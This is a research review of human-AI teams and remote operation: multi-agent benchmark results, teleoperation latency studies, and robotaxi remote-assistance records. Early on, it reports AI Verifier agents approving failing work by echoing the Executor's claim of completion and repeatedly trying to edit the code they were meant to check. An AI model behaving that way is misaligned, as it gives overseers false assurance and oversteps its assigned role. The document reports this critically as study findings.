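Kim and colleagues first tested teams of only AI agents. On 155 tasks, a three-agent team scored an average of just 0.5 points more than one agent with full access, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But on the fifth of tasks where the single agent did worst, the team scored 15.7 points higher. On the three-fifths where the single agent did best, the team scored about 7 to 10 points lower.

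Some of the loss came from the Verifier, since removing it raised the average score by 5.5 points. In a separate set of runs with three compact models, Verifiers approved 49% of the failing work on which they gave a verdict. Some approved it without looking at the evidence, and others repeated the Executor's claim that the job was complete. The rate ranged from 36% for GPT-5.4 Mini to 77% for Gemini-3 Flash, so the overall figure can't be generalized to other AI checkers. The overall rate falls to 22% if the many cases with no verdict are counted as not approved.

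Information also got lost between planning and execution. In 792 runs, the Planner's messages contained an average of 79% of the critical terms in the requirements, but only 24% appeared in the Executor's commands and results. The Executor may have acted on some terms without repeating them, so the true loss is probably smaller. The ACT-R pilot had a different weakness, which was that it seldom offered its teammates information.

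Written instructions alone did not keep the agents in their roles. In a comparison on 25 tasks, Kim and colleagues told agents which role to play but gave them shared tools and a shared message history. The Verifiers tried to edit the Executor's code 256 times, compared with 72 times in the isolated environments. The teams passed 43% of their runs with shared tools and history and 41% in the isolated environments, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A company that looked only at finished work would not notice that its independent checker was also trying to edit the code.

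### People working with language models

The same software lets people take the roles. Kim and colleagues report 40 sessions with 18 people, who worked alone, in teams of three, or with two AI agents. In the mixed teams, the AI agents planned and carried out the work and the person acted as Verifier.

| Measure | One person alone | One person with two AI agents | Three people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sessions | 12 | 17 | 11 |
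| Median time | 11 minutes | 3 minutes | 26 minutes |
| Median number of actions | 6 | 2 | 39 |
| Sessions in which people declared the work a pass | Not recorded | 16 | 11 |
| Average share of the grader's checks passed | 80% | 79% | 60% |
| Sessions that passed every check | 1 | 4 | 0 |

The figures in the last row may be too low, because the researchers couldn't fully reproduce one of the software tests when grading the work afterwards. Even so, people approved work that still had faults. Those working with AI agents often approved it quickly, and nine of the 17 sessions ended in less than three minutes.

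The table doesn't show whether people relied too much on the AI, although their quick approval looks like it. The mixed teams passed about the same share of checks as people working alone, in roughly a quarter of the time. That trade might be reasonable if the remaining faults were minor, but three minutes was too short if one of them was a security hole, and the average share of checks passed doesn't distinguish between the two.

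The study also does not show which arrangement works best. Participants picked their own tasks and chose how to work, and the three-person teams mostly had hard tasks. The mixed teams attempted five of the 20 tasks Kim and colleagues had planned to study, but the people working alone and the three-person teams attempted none of those five. A difference between the columns could therefore come from the task, the people or the AI.

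Kim and colleagues contrast AI Verifiers, which often approved failing work, with human teams, who rarely blamed their problems on missed verification. Only four of 32 survey responses named missed verification, while 17 named time pressure and 14 named information missing between roles. But people who overlook a fault have no reason to report it. The human Verifiers in three-person teams approved every submission, although none of the submissions passed all the checks. The survey shows what participants found difficult, but it gives little reason to think that they checked more carefully than the AI did.

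The study's rules for later analysis would leave out most of the quick approvals. A mixed session is included in comparisons of results only if it lasted at least five minutes and the person reported rarely overriding the grader. At least nine of the 17 sessions do not meet the second condition. This filter makes sense for estimating what an attentive person and an AI can achieve together, but researchers need to include inattentive people to predict what will happen in an ordinary office.

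### When a mixed team beats its best member

A human-AI team can do better than the person would alone and still do worse than the AI would alone. *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (Tong, 2026), a review of work on human-AI collaboration, reports that in meta-analysis, which pools the results of many studies, teams of people and AI tend to do worse than the AI alone at making judgements or decisions. They tend to do better at creating content or formulating problems.

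A careful person can lower the score in a decision task by reviewing an AI's answers. Suppose an AI makes 100 yes-or-no decisions and gets 90 right. A person reviews them and reverses 4 of the 10 wrong answers, but also 8 of the 90 right ones. The team gets 90 + 4 − 8 = 86 right, which is worse than the AI alone, even though the person caught 40% of the errors and wrongly reversed only about 9% of the correct answers. If the person would have got 75 right without help, the team still does better than the person alone.

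When an AI is right 90% of the time, it gives nine correct answers for every wrong one, so review helps only if the reviewer is more than nine times as likely to reverse a wrong answer as a right one. This gets harder as AI systems improve. At 99% accuracy, the ratio must exceed 99. A person can more easily improve the result in content creation, by keeping the good parts of a draft and rewriting the rest.

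TeamBench gives a reason to consider a task's difficulty as well as its type. Its AI teams did better than a single agent on tasks where the single agent struggled, and worse on tasks where it already did well, though all the tasks required some planning and production. The teams included no people, so the result may not hold for teams that do. Still, it suggests that an average over many tasks can hide when a second team member is useful, and that a pooled result from older studies may not predict how a stronger AI will affect the same job.

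### How far the results transfer

Experiments on "human-AI teams" cover very different arrangements. *What Types of Human-AI Teams Exist?* (Hughes and Habli, 2026) reviews 53 experimental papers published before April 2025 and classifies the teams by how closely members depend on one another, whether they can swap roles, who leads and how they communicate. Five combinations of these features occurred at least three times.

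| Type of team | Studies | How the members work together |
|---|---|---|
| AI assistant | 18 | The AI makes a recommendation and one person decides |
| Ad hoc dependency | 11 | Three or more members with different roles work closely and share the lead |
| Ad hoc forced dependency | 6 | One person leads one AI, and they must exchange actions or information to finish |
| Paired equanimity | 4 | One person and one AI have the same role and share the lead |
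| Group equanimity | 3 | Three or more members have the same role and share the lead |

Crews that photograph targets from a simulated aircraft belong to the second type. The mixed teams in TeamBench are closest to the first, because a person approves work that AI agents have already done. Findings about how crew members anticipate one another may therefore do little to explain why a lone reviewer approves work too quickly.

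Experiments that use the same game can also involve different types of team. In both Overcooked experiments in the review, the person directed the AI, so they belong to the third type. In most of Carroll and colleagues' kitchens, either cook could do any of the jobs and nobody was in charge, which fits the fourth type better. An agent has little need to learn when to follow and when to lead if its partner gives the orders.

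Hughes and Habli also question whether all these arrangements are teams. A widely used definition requires members to have unique abilities and to act as teammates. By their count, applying it strictly would exclude 25 of the 54 studies in the papers. For example, an assistant that recommends a label for a photograph would count as a tool rather than a teammate, and two players with identical roles would lack unique abilities.

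The review included only papers with "human-AI team" or a close variant in the title or keywords, so it could miss work on "human-autonomy teams" and on zero-shot coordination. Only one researcher classified the studies, using categories developed for human teams. Hughes and Habli argue that findings are unlikely to transfer between very different types of team, but they compared descriptions of teams, not experimental results.

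The Overcooked results partly support their caution, because findings varied even within one game. The agent trained with a human model had a clear advantage in some of Carroll and colleagues' kitchens. It had little or no advantage in two others, one where neither cook could complete a dish alone and one where the best plan was to pass onions across a counter. The human model predicted people poorly in those kitchens, so the agent had learned to work with a partner that behaved differently from real people.

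## Experiments with remote operators

Unlike the two cooks in Overcooked, who see the same kitchen at the same moment, a remote operator sees a distant machine through cameras, a fraction of a second late, and may join only after something has gone wrong. Researchers have measured how delay affects steering and how much an AI's help can make remote operation easier. Their experiments are less informative about how quickly a person can make sense of an unfamiliar scene.

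### How much delay a driver can tolerate

The office of US Senator Edward J. Markey said in *Remote Back Seat Operators*, its 2026 report on robotaxi companies, that 300 milliseconds of latency can make remote driving "dangerous". It cited *Teleoperation* (Neumeier, Wintersberger and colleagues, 2019), a simulator experiment in which 28 people drove with delays of 0, 150 and 300 milliseconds on courses that included a row of pylons, a parking task and a double bend.

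*Driving Through the Network* (Trautmannsheimer, Azab and Diermeyer, 2026) summarises results in which remote driving got worse at a delay of about 300 milliseconds. The effect was clearest when people drove among pylons, and they often coped with this delay in simpler or slower driving. A delay of 150 milliseconds made no significant difference.

The experiment therefore supports a claim about driving performance, which is weaker than a claim about danger. In a letter to the companies that February, the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026) had written that 300 milliseconds "can reduce driving performance", which matches the original finding. To estimate crash risk from worse steering, researchers would also need to know the traffic, the speed and how drivers behave when a mistake can hurt someone. The Senate report acknowledges that no research has set a latency limit for remote assistance.

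Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The Effects of Communication Delay on Human Performance and Neurocognitive Responses*, tested delays in smaller steps, from 0 to 500 milliseconds in increments of 100. Ten young adults used a joystick to steer a simulated robot along a route. Their speed first fell significantly, and their distance from the route first rose significantly, when the delay increased from 200 to 300 milliseconds. Their brain activity changed at a shorter delay, between 100 and 200 milliseconds, in ways that previous research links to mental effort. People may therefore work harder to compensate for delays too short to visibly worsen their steering.

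Chen and colleagues suggest 400 milliseconds as the maximum allowable delay, because speed and brain activity changed little between 400 and 500. But participants were already slower and less accurate by 400 milliseconds, and their accuracy kept falling as the delay grew. If their effort levelled off, they may simply have reached their limit. With ten participants, the lack of a significant difference is also weak evidence that two delays have the same effect.

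Trautmannsheimer and colleagues had 25 people each drive a simulated route five times from a car seat with a steering wheel, pedals and three large screens. The route included hazards such as roadworks, a rolling box, passengers getting off a bus and a faulty level crossing. They varied both the delay and the amount of data in the video, because a poor mobile connection often makes both worse. Longer delays and poorer video each increased the drivers' workload but had only modest effects on their driving.

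The result looks milder than the other two, partly because the researchers counted delay differently. Their equipment already had a delay of about 413 milliseconds, so an "extra 300 milliseconds" meant a total of about 700, and the experiment compared a long delay with longer ones. Chen and colleagues, by contrast, added delay only between the joystick and the robot. Thresholds from different experiments are comparable only if the researchers measured delay the same way, for example as the total time between moving a control and seeing the result.

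Trautmannsheimer and colleagues also found that drivers with an extra 300 milliseconds of delay and fairly clear video stayed within 2 kilometres an hour of their speed under the best conditions. They could not establish this for the same delay with heavily compressed video. But a driver who keeps the same speed isn't necessarily as safe, because the car travels farther before each response takes effect. The people in Chen's experiment slowed down as the delay grew, and the researchers interpret this as deliberately trading speed for control.

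Simulators are more realistic for remote driving than for ordinary driving, because a real remote driver also sits in a fixed seat and looks at screens. But a participant who hits a simulated pedestrian can carry on, so participants may take chances that a professional would not. On the other hand, professionals can practise for months with their own system's delay, whereas these participants had only a short practice drive. The laboratory results could therefore err in either direction.

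### Steady and variable delay

Delay on a mobile network changes from moment to moment. *Feasibility Assessment of Remote Driving via Latency Analysis* (2026) cites earlier work in which remote operation tolerated small, steady delays better than highly variable ones. Neumeier and colleagues, however, found that variable latency did not necessarily make driving worse. These findings can both be correct, because small, steady delays differ from highly variable ones in size as well as variability. A fair test of variability has to keep the average delay the same.

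Suppose a driver makes no extra errors until the delay reaches 250 milliseconds, and then makes one more per minute for every further 100 milliseconds. A steady delay of 300 milliseconds causes half an extra error per minute. If the delay is 100 milliseconds half the time and 500 the other half, the average is still 300, but the driver makes 1.25 extra errors per minute. If the delay varies between 50 and 250, the driver makes no extra errors. On these assumptions, variation does harm when it pushes the delay past 250 milliseconds.

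The example leaves out anticipation. A driver can learn to turn the wheel a fixed time before a bend when the delay is constant, but can't do this reliably when the delay varies. Variable delay would therefore be worse than constant delay, even if the delay alone caused the same average number of errors in both cases.

Delays on real connections sometimes exceed the 300-millisecond mark. Trautmannsheimer and colleagues cite 4G measurements from US city driving that averaged about 82 milliseconds, and other US measurements as high as 358. Neumeier (2023), in *Enabling Teleoperated Driving in Everyday's Traffic Scenarios*, measured mobile networks from moving cars in Germany. He concluded that remote driving was possible in principle, but the networks varied too much for constant use. One of his remedies is software that recommends a lower speed when the delay grows.

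The car itself can also add delay. *5G-Enabled Teleoperated Driving* (2025) compared steering commands with a real car's response over about 250 seconds of driving. The combined delay from the network and the steering system was usually small, but it could reach 750 milliseconds. The researchers judged from these measurements that the system was safe only below 20 kilometres an hour, but they did not test how often drivers crashed at higher speeds. At 20 kilometres an hour, a car travels 4.2 metres in 750 milliseconds, the same distance that a car at 50 kilometres an hour travels in 300 milliseconds.

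### Delay in remote surgery

Surgeons work at much lower speeds, but within millimetres of tissue they must not damage. Drawing on earlier literature, Varga and Haidegger's 2026 workshop paper *Teleoperation Bottlenecks* lists a total delay below about 200 milliseconds as ideal for surgery and below about 300 as acceptable. These figures are similar to the thresholds for driving, but they apply to a different task and are not strict safety limits.

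Force feedback needs a much faster connection. Varga and Haidegger put the limit for the round trip between the instrument and the surgeon's hand at 10 milliseconds. Light in an optical fibre covers about 2,000 kilometres in that time, so the surgeon could be at most 1,000 kilometres away even if the equipment added no delay. A surgeon on another continent might therefore have an acceptable picture but could not get direct force feedback within this limit. The system would need to handle contact forces locally or work without force feedback.

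### Joining a scene without warning

The people in the driving experiments were already at the wheel when each problem appeared. Trautmannsheimer and colleagues placed their hazards close together on a single route so that drivers could go straight from one to the next. This avoided more than 30 separate runs and kept participants alert. But a remote operator who has just been helping another car needs to notice the request, find the relevant camera, work out why the car has stopped and decide what to do. The experiment does not measure how long those steps take.

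How much that time matters depends on what the car is doing. If it is waiting safely at the kerb, ten seconds spent looking around are a small inconvenience. A car moving at 50 kilometres an hour covers almost 140 metres in ten seconds, so its safety can't depend on an operator who has only just joined. Even a fast response may be a bad sign if the operator has missed a cyclist. Researchers could check for this by blanking the screens shortly after a takeover and asking the operator what was near the car and where it was heading.

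Graf (2024), in *Far Out*, developed displays for several of these steps. One shows what may have caused the car to request a takeover, so the operator doesn't have to search the whole scene for a reason. Another system uses the operator's head position and gaze to predict which camera view they need. A third display, the "predictive corridor", shows where the car is likely to be and the area it will travel through if the connection fails. This lets the operator see the effect of the delay and judge whether the car has room to stop without help.

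Varga and Haidegger argue that extra cameras and sensors can overload operators unless the system combines the outputs into a single picture. They cite studies in which overlays with task-relevant cues reduced collisions and helped people finish more tasks, without any change to the network.

Operators also need a picture good enough to react to. Trautmannsheimer and colleagues describe an experiment by Hoffmann and colleagues on compressed video. At the two poorest quality levels reported, people reacted significantly more slowly and considered the video unsuitable for remote operation. At a better level, they noticed that the picture had got worse, but their measured performance did not drop significantly. Good test results at that level may therefore be falsely reassuring, and an operator's complaint about the picture may be an early warning.

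Short sessions also leave out the long, uneventful watches that worried Bainbridge. An operator on a night shift may have to respond to one urgent request after hours of routine ones, while a participant in an experiment can expect a rolling box or a faulty crossing every few minutes.

### Dividing attention among several machines

A company saves labour if one person can look after several machines, but it needs to know how this affects waiting times and errors. *The Impacts of Unreliable Autonomy in Human-Robot Collaboration* (Lin, Unni Krishnan and Li, 2023) offers some evidence about attention from an experiment with a single remote robot arm that sorted objects. Participants looked at the important parts of the scene 71% of the time when they controlled the arm by hand, but 48% of the time when they supervised the software. One participant liked supervising because "I can focus on other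 duties even if the robot is unreliable".

This does not mean that one person could supervise two arms. Both might need attention at the same moment, and a person who is looking at one may miss an error by the other. Requests for help also form queues long before the operator has no free time left. If requests arrive at random and take varying amounts of time, a standard estimate is

average wait = average handling time × b / (1 − b)

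where b is the share of the time that the operator is busy. In a made-up fleet, each car asks for help once an hour and each request takes an average of one minute:

| Cars for one operator | Share of time busy | Average wait before help starts |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 50% | 1 minute |
| 45 | 75% | 3 minutes |
| 54 | 90% | 9 minutes |

Adding nine cars to a fleet of 45 triples the wait. The formula overstates the longest waits, because a car that is already waiting won't send a second request, but the wait still rises steeply. If two operators share requests from 90 cars, each is still busy 75% of the time, but the average wait falls from three minutes to about 1.3 because either operator can take the next request.

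The calculation leaves out errors and assumes that a queue doesn't change how long operators spend on each request. Under pressure, they might look less carefully, which would shorten the queue but let more hazards through. To measure both effects, researchers could give the same operators one, five and ten simulated cars, plant the same hazards in each condition, and record wrong answers and response times.

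### When people want the AI's help

Lin and colleagues designed their experiment mainly to compare ways of sharing the work. Thirteen people used a hand-held controller to operate a remote robot arm while watching it through cameras. They had to pick up three coloured objects in a set order and put each into the matching box, which took six actions.

With manual control, the participant made every movement. With shared control, the participant moved the arm close to an object or box, and the software inferred the goal from their gaze and the arm's position. After the participant pressed a button to approve, the software did the precise grasping or placing. With supervisory control, the software performed the whole sequence while the participant confirmed its actions and corrected mistakes. In the first part of the experiment, the software made no errors.

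| Average result | Manual control | Shared control | Supervisory control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to finish | 116 seconds | 83 seconds | 44 seconds |
| Distance travelled by the gripper | 4.5 metres | 3.1 metres | 1.9 metres |
| Workload reported by participants | 65 | 37 | 7 |
| Usability rating out of 100 | 57 | 77 | 93 |

Twelve of the 13 people preferred supervisory control. The task suited it well because the researchers had given the software the locations of the objects and boxes in advance. In a cluttered kitchen, the software would first have to find them, which would use up some of the time saved.

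The same people then worked with software programmed to make one, two or three errors in the six actions. It either chose the wrong object or box, or chose correctly but missed the grasp or placed the object off target. Participants could correct an error only before the action was complete, and failed in 5 of 78 attempts with shared control and 7 of 78 with supervisory control. That difference is too small to show which arrangement is safer.

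Wrong choices generally made the arm travel farther and required more physical effort than clumsy movements, because the operator had to move the arm to another object instead of adjusting its position slightly. Twelve participants said they were more willing to use the AI's help if its errors were missed grasps or placements. Operators may therefore accept an AI that often misses by a centimetre more readily than one that occasionally heads for the wrong object.

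When errors were occasional, 12 participants still preferred supervisory control. When they were frequent, five preferred supervisory control and five preferred manual control. Some participants largely gave up on the software, using it for only one or two of the six actions, while others let it continue and stepped in when necessary.

The times from the first part help explain why many people kept using the software. Manual control took 116 seconds for six actions, or about 19 seconds each. If the software finished the sequence in 44 seconds and the participant had to redo three actions by hand, the total would be about 102 seconds, still faster than manual control. But if each correction took more than 24 seconds, for example because the arm had to return an object first, three errors would make the software slower than manual control.

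Dragan and Srinivasa estimated a much lower error limit for aggressive help, 16%, probably because their users had to push against a moving arm, whereas Lin and colleagues' participants could reject an action before it finished. Lin and colleagues' participants also knew the correct order of the colours, so they could easily recognise a wrong choice. Operators who don't know which object is right would catch fewer of these errors.

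Three participants also complained that switching back to correct an error was tedious, and for that reason did not prefer a higher level of autonomy. Nine found errors more acceptable late in the task. Most participants were experienced video game players, who may find a hand-held controller easier to use than other people do. The gap between manual control and the AI's help could therefore be wider for the general public.

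In *Should Teleoperation Be like Driving in a Car?* (2024), remote operators drove a miniature vehicle either with a steering wheel or by entering its path and speed separately, using a mouse and keyboard or a touchscreen. They preferred separate entry even though they completed the task faster with the wheel. A company that expects operators to work all day might reasonably accept the slower method.

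In *Uncoupled Shared Control Designs for Teleoperation of Highly-Automated Vehicles*, Schimpe (2023) developed two ways for software to correct a remote driver's unsafe commands. One changes only the speed, and the other can also change the steering. The speed-only version avoids a common source of conflict because it can't pull the car to the left of an obstacle when the driver has chosen to pass on the right. But it also can't steer around a hazard that the driver has noticed too late to stop for.

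### Whether people or networks are the main limit

Varga and Haidegger argue that human limits now constrain remote operation more than networks do. In their view, 5G can meet the delay and data requirements of most applications under favourable conditions. Operators still have to understand the scene, manage their workload and learn the controls, so better training, displays and shared control should help more than a slightly faster connection.

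They support this with earlier research and a small trial of their own. Five people with different levels of experience used a surgical research robot to guide a loop along a bent wire without touching it. Performance varied strongly with experience, even though the round-trip delay stayed below 20 milliseconds. Force feedback generally helped the experienced operators, but novices struggled to interpret it.

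The trial shows that some people operate poorly even on a good network. It can't show whether the network or the operator's skill matters more, because the researchers never made the network worse and did not measure workload or how much each person got done. A direct test would give novices and experts the same task with both short and long delays. If experts with a 300-millisecond delay did better than novices with almost none, that would support the argument that skill matters more for that task.

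For remote driving, Varga and Haidegger's overview lists two current bottlenecks: the operator's awareness of the situation and the rare moments when a network's delay is far above its average. Whatever the average, a long delay could still occur just as a child steps into the road. Part of the 750-millisecond delay in the 5G test came from the car's steering system, and a better network or operator would not fix that part.

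The argument is more convincing for machines that can pause. In Lin and colleagues' experiment, supervisory control cut the time by more than half with the same people and cameras. A brief loss of connection would not necessarily have caused harm while the arm stood still. A remote driver in moving traffic needs the skills that Varga and Haidegger emphasise, and also a connection that works when the driver has to brake.

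## Records from robotaxis, surgical robots and home robots

Robotaxi companies help their cars remotely every day, on a scale no laboratory can match, but they publish little about how well this works. Much of what the public knows comes from letters to Senator Markey, who questioned seven US companies in February 2026. Interiano (2026) told him in *Aurora's Responses to Request for Information* that Aurora's driverless trucks must stay safe even if nobody answers a request for help. All seven companies claimed that their software would ignore dangerous advice. They differ in how much control their staff have over the vehicle, with the greatest difference between Waymo and Tesla.

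### How a request for help travels

A Waymo car sends a request for help when a scene is ambiguous, sometimes even when it could confidently continue alone. The company's system passes the request to an available human agent with the right certification for that kind of question. The agent may only have to check whether the car is empty or clean, or may have to suggest a path around an obstacle. After answering, the agent returns to a shared pool that handles requests from the whole fleet.

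In its letter to Markey, Waymo gave the average time from request to answer only as "a matter of seconds" and said the software resolves the vast majority of its questions before an agent replies. The software can delay following advice as well as reject it. In one of Waymo's examples, the car held back from a suggested path because a cyclist was about to cross it. When the road was clear, the car backed up to make room, and the agent suggested rejoining the road.

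A senior team at Waymo, all in the United States, deals with collisions, police officers and tow trucks. The team can also do something close to remote driving. If a car has stopped beside the shoulder of a fast road, they can use a tool to prompt it to creep out of the lane at 2 mph, with its wheels at a fixed angle. Waymo wrote in February 2026 that nobody had used this tool outside training.

Tesla gives its operators more control. After a request for help from a car or passenger, an operator can advise the software, change the car's path or destination, restart its systems or move it a short way forwards or backwards. If all these fail, the operator can drive the car. It must be moving at 2 mph or less before the operator takes control, and cannot go faster than 10 mph afterwards. Elsewhere in its letter, Tesla said the car must be stationary before the operator takes control. The software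 also checks the connection and the vehicle's state before it accepts commands.

Tesla calls this a rare last resort and argues that it lets operators move a badly placed car without waiting for field staff or the emergency services. That is an advantage, because a car that operators can only advise may have to stay where it is. But an operator who steers the car is a remote driver and faces all the problems that delay causes.

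### What the seven companies disclosed

The table draws on the companies' letters and on figures that some of them later sent to the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey. The latencies are one-way.

| Company | Latency in milliseconds | Where remote staff work | Driving licence | Can staff drive the vehicle? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Not given | Texas and Pennsylvania | US | No |
| May Mobility | 100–140, worst case 500 | Michigan | US | No |
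| Motional | 300 from car to staff, 80 back | Nevada | US, with a few exceptions for disability | No |
| Nuro | 200 | United States | US | No |
| Tesla | Not given | Texas and California | US, held for at least three years | Yes, up to 10 mph |
| Waymo | 150 from US centres, 250 from abroad | Arizona, Michigan and the Philippines | US or Philippine | No, apart from the 2 mph tool |
| Zoox | Worst case 333 | United States | US | No |

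The latency figures are hard to compare because Waymo reported a median, May Mobility reported a usual range, and the published figure for Zoox is a worst case. Motional's figures add up to a round trip of 380 milliseconds. If Waymo's overseas connection is equally fast in both directions, its round trip takes 500 milliseconds.

Markey's office objects to Waymo's overseas staff partly because of this delay. Waymo answered that the route through the network matters more than physical distance, and said its US centres have the same latency despite being more than 1,000 miles apart. Neither argument shows that the overseas delay is dangerous. Using overseas rather than US staff adds about 200 milliseconds to a round trip, or 4% of a five-second exchange. The delay would matter far more to someone steering, but Tesla, whose operators sometimes steer, gave no latency figure.

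The office's objection about licences concerns what the staff know. About half of Waymo's agents work in the Philippines and need a licence valid there, not a US one. Waymo trains them in the road rules where its cars drive and retrains all agents every six months. A US licence is some evidence that a person knows the rules, but neither a licence nor a course shows how often agents give wrong answers, such as the one an agent gave about a school bus in Austin. Waymo could answer the objection by testing agents at every site on the same recorded scenes and publishing the error rates.

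In 2025 the certification company TÜV SÜD audited Waymo's remote assistance programme and spent several days at one of its centres. According to Waymo, the auditors confirmed that the programme followed the industry's best practice and counted as assistance rather than driving. Such an audit can establish that a company trains its agents as it claims to, but it cannot replace a count of the wrong answers those agents give.

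Working conditions also vary. Aurora's staff work 12-hour shifts, by day or night. May Mobility's staff work shifts of seven and three-quarter hours, with a ten-minute break after every 75 minutes. Waymo measures how quickly its agents handle requests as well as whether they answer correctly, and withdraws their certification when they make a mistake. Measuring speed could encourage hasty answers, although the risk of losing certification could counter that. None of the companies published data linking shift length, breaks or targets to errors.

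### What staffing figures leave out

All seven companies refused to tell Markey how often their staff intervene. May Mobility argued that the numbers could be misleading because the industry has no standard way to count interventions. Waymo called its figures trade secrets and said that a count of requests would reveal little about its software, because most requests never need an answer. That is a good reason to also publish how many requests were answered and how many answers changed what the car did.

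Waymo has about 70 agents on duty for 3,000 vehicles, which puts a rough upper limit on how often agents can answer requests from the cars. Keeping 70 agents on duty around the clock provides 11,760 hours of work a week. Waymo's cars cover about 4 million miles a week, or 340 miles per hour of agent time. If the agents never paused, they could answer one request every 2.8 miles at 30 seconds per answer, or one every 28 miles at five minutes per answer. The true frequency could be far lower, because a company needs spare staff for busy periods.

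Motional reported a trend instead of a rate. In 2022, about 90% of its remote interactions helped a car past an unusual stationary obstacle. By 2026 the share was about 6%, which Motional credits to better software. But the share could have fallen either because obstacle requests became rarer or because other requests became more common. Suppose there were 100 interactions in 2022, 90 of them about obstacles. The share would fall to 6% if the other 10 remained and fewer than one obstacle request was left, or if all 90 remained and the other requests grew from 10 to 1,410. Motional's explanation is more plausible than the second case.

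Markey also asked for details of every crash or near miss in which remote help played a part. Motional answered that it had none, and Waymo withheld the information as confidential. Tesla did not address the question in its reply of 26 March 2026, although its remote operators had crashed two cars by then.

### Five crashes under remote driving

Tesla had reported both crashes to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator. NHTSA's *Incident Reporting for Automated Driving Systems* describes the standing order that requires certain manufacturers and operators to report certain crashes. But Tesla had asked NHTSA to black out its written descriptions as confidential business information. The descriptions became public in May 2026. Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis* reported that remote operators had been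 driving in at least two of the crashes.

A third crash soon followed. Electrek's *Tesla remote operator crashed a ‘Robotaxi’ in Houston, NHTSA data shows* describes it from Tesla's account to the regulator. UA.News' *Five Tesla crashes recorded in the US during remote control*, which summarizes later Electrek reporting, adds two more crashes from data NHTSA published in September.

| Date | City | What happened under remote control | Speed |
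|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Austin | The car mounted a kerb and hit a metal fence | 8 mph |
| January 2026 | Austin | The car hit a barrier at a construction site | 9 mph |
| May 2026 | Houston | The car left a dead-end road and hit a tree stump on a grassy slope | 2 mph |
| August 2026 | Dallas | The car hit a parked SUV while passing between it and a concrete mixer | 0.4 mph |
| August 2026 | Austin | The car hit a dumpster in an alley, opposite a utility pole | 1 mph |

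The damage was small. Tesla reported no injuries in the three most recent crashes, and the cars in the two earlier crashes carried a safety monitor but no passengers. All five cars were within the 10 mph limit, which suggests that the limit kept the crashes minor.

In the first crash, the safety monitor had asked for support because the software was not moving the car forward. The remote operator took over, accelerated and turned left into the kerb. The later crashes happened in tight or awkward places, where a driver in the car could get out and look. Looking might not have helped in Houston, since Tesla described the stump as hidden. It is unclear from the published accounts whether the cause was latency, a poor view or a simple mistake, and each would need a different remedy.

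Companies file federal crash reports only after a crash, so an operator who frees a car from a dead end without hitting anything does not appear in them. The reports can therefore show how many remote interventions went wrong, but not how many there were. Electrek writes that every remote intervention in a crash report ended in a collision, which is true only because of this filing rule. Motorhead (2026), in *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans*, a financial newsletter, makes a similar slip when it cites operators "intervening 5 times" as a reason to doubt Tesla's claim to Level 4 automation.

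The crash rate is

crashes per takeover = crashes under remote driving / all remote takeovers

Tesla has not published how many times its operators took over. Five crashes would mean that one takeover in ten ended in a crash if there had been 50 takeovers, or one in 4,000 if there had been 20,000. Even if the total were known, five crashes would be too few to estimate the rate precisely. With 1,000 takeovers, the observed rate would be 0.5%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.2% to 1.2%.

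UA.News counts 36 separate robotaxi incident reports from Tesla, so remote driving accounts for about 14% of them. That percentage cannot replace the missing rate, because it would rise if the software crashed less often, even if the remote operators drove as before.

A fair assessment would also compare the harm done when a remote operator moves a stuck car, when the car waits for a person to arrive, and when the software tries again. Operators take over where the software has already failed, so their crash rate per mile should be higher than in ordinary driving. For this comparison, Tesla would have to publish the number of takeovers, how long its cars blocked the road and what happened in each case.

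### What counts as a remote-driving crash

The total of five also depends on how Tesla fills in the form. The Houston report was the first of Tesla's 22 reports at the time to list the operator as "Remote". The two earlier crashes did not have that label, so a search of that field would have missed them even after Tesla released the descriptions. The two August crashes had the label, which made them easier to find.

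NHTSA's *Standing General Order 2021-01 Incident Report*, the guide to the data, warns that reports may be incomplete or unverified. In a Tesla report from June 2026, for example, the car is coming to a stop in the written description but backing up on the form. The guide also warns that a company's access to crash data can affect what it reports. A company whose cars send back detailed sensor records may learn of a light scrape that another company misses, so the company with better monitoring could appear to have the worse crash record.

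Tesla's redactions hid evidence in its favour as well as its mistakes. The descriptions released in May showed that other drivers had caused most of its robotaxi crashes, often by running into the back of the car. Until then, outsiders could not tell those crashes from the ones that Tesla's software or staff had caused. Electrek, which had criticised the secrecy, acknowledged that the release made Tesla's record look better. It reported that Tesla had been the only company to redact every description, while Waymo, Zoox and others filed detailed accounts.

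### When many cars ask at once

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about a third of San Francisco and knocked out traffic lights. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes send an agent a request to confirm the decision. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but they sent so many requests at once that a backlog built up, and some cars waited for answers in already jammed streets.

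Mass Transit's *CA* (2026) reconstructs the evening from the mayor's text messages to Waymo's chief executive. At 5:46 pm he told her that a car was blocking a fire engine on its way to a fire. Waymo suspended its service at 6 pm, but the mayor kept sending her the locations of stuck cars. At 8:24 pm, after they had spoken by phone, she told him that all the reported locations were clear. Waymo's staff had not been answering requests from the cars, and for a time the city could not get answers from them either. Waymo later apologised at a city hearing for having been so hard to reach.

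A small staff can serve a large fleet only if the cars need help at different times. Suppose each of 3,000 cars has a 1% chance of needing an agent at any given moment. If the cars need help independently of one another, about 30 will need an agent at once, and the number will almost never exceed 50, so 70 agents are plenty. Now suppose 800 of the cars are in one city, and a power cut there raises their chance to 10%. Those cars will need about 80 agents and the other 2,200 will need about 22, so a staff of 70 will be about 30 people short.

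The shortage can make itself worse, because a car waiting for an answer blocks others, which may then need help too. Stanford Law School's Center for Internet and Society noted that some robotaxis were blocking others, so somebody may have had to free them in a particular order. An agent who handles one car's question at a time may not see which car to move first.

Koopman told Fortune (2025) that the problem looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software. The distinction is useful, but the two are linked, because the software's requests to remote staff caused the overload. Cyprus Mail's *Waymo's San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026) reports that Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road-safety regulator, wants the federal government to require backup remote staff for such emergencies. Zoox told Markey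 that it can also reduce demand on its staff by putting fewer robotaxis on the road when they are too busy. That would help most if the company acted before the cars were stuck.

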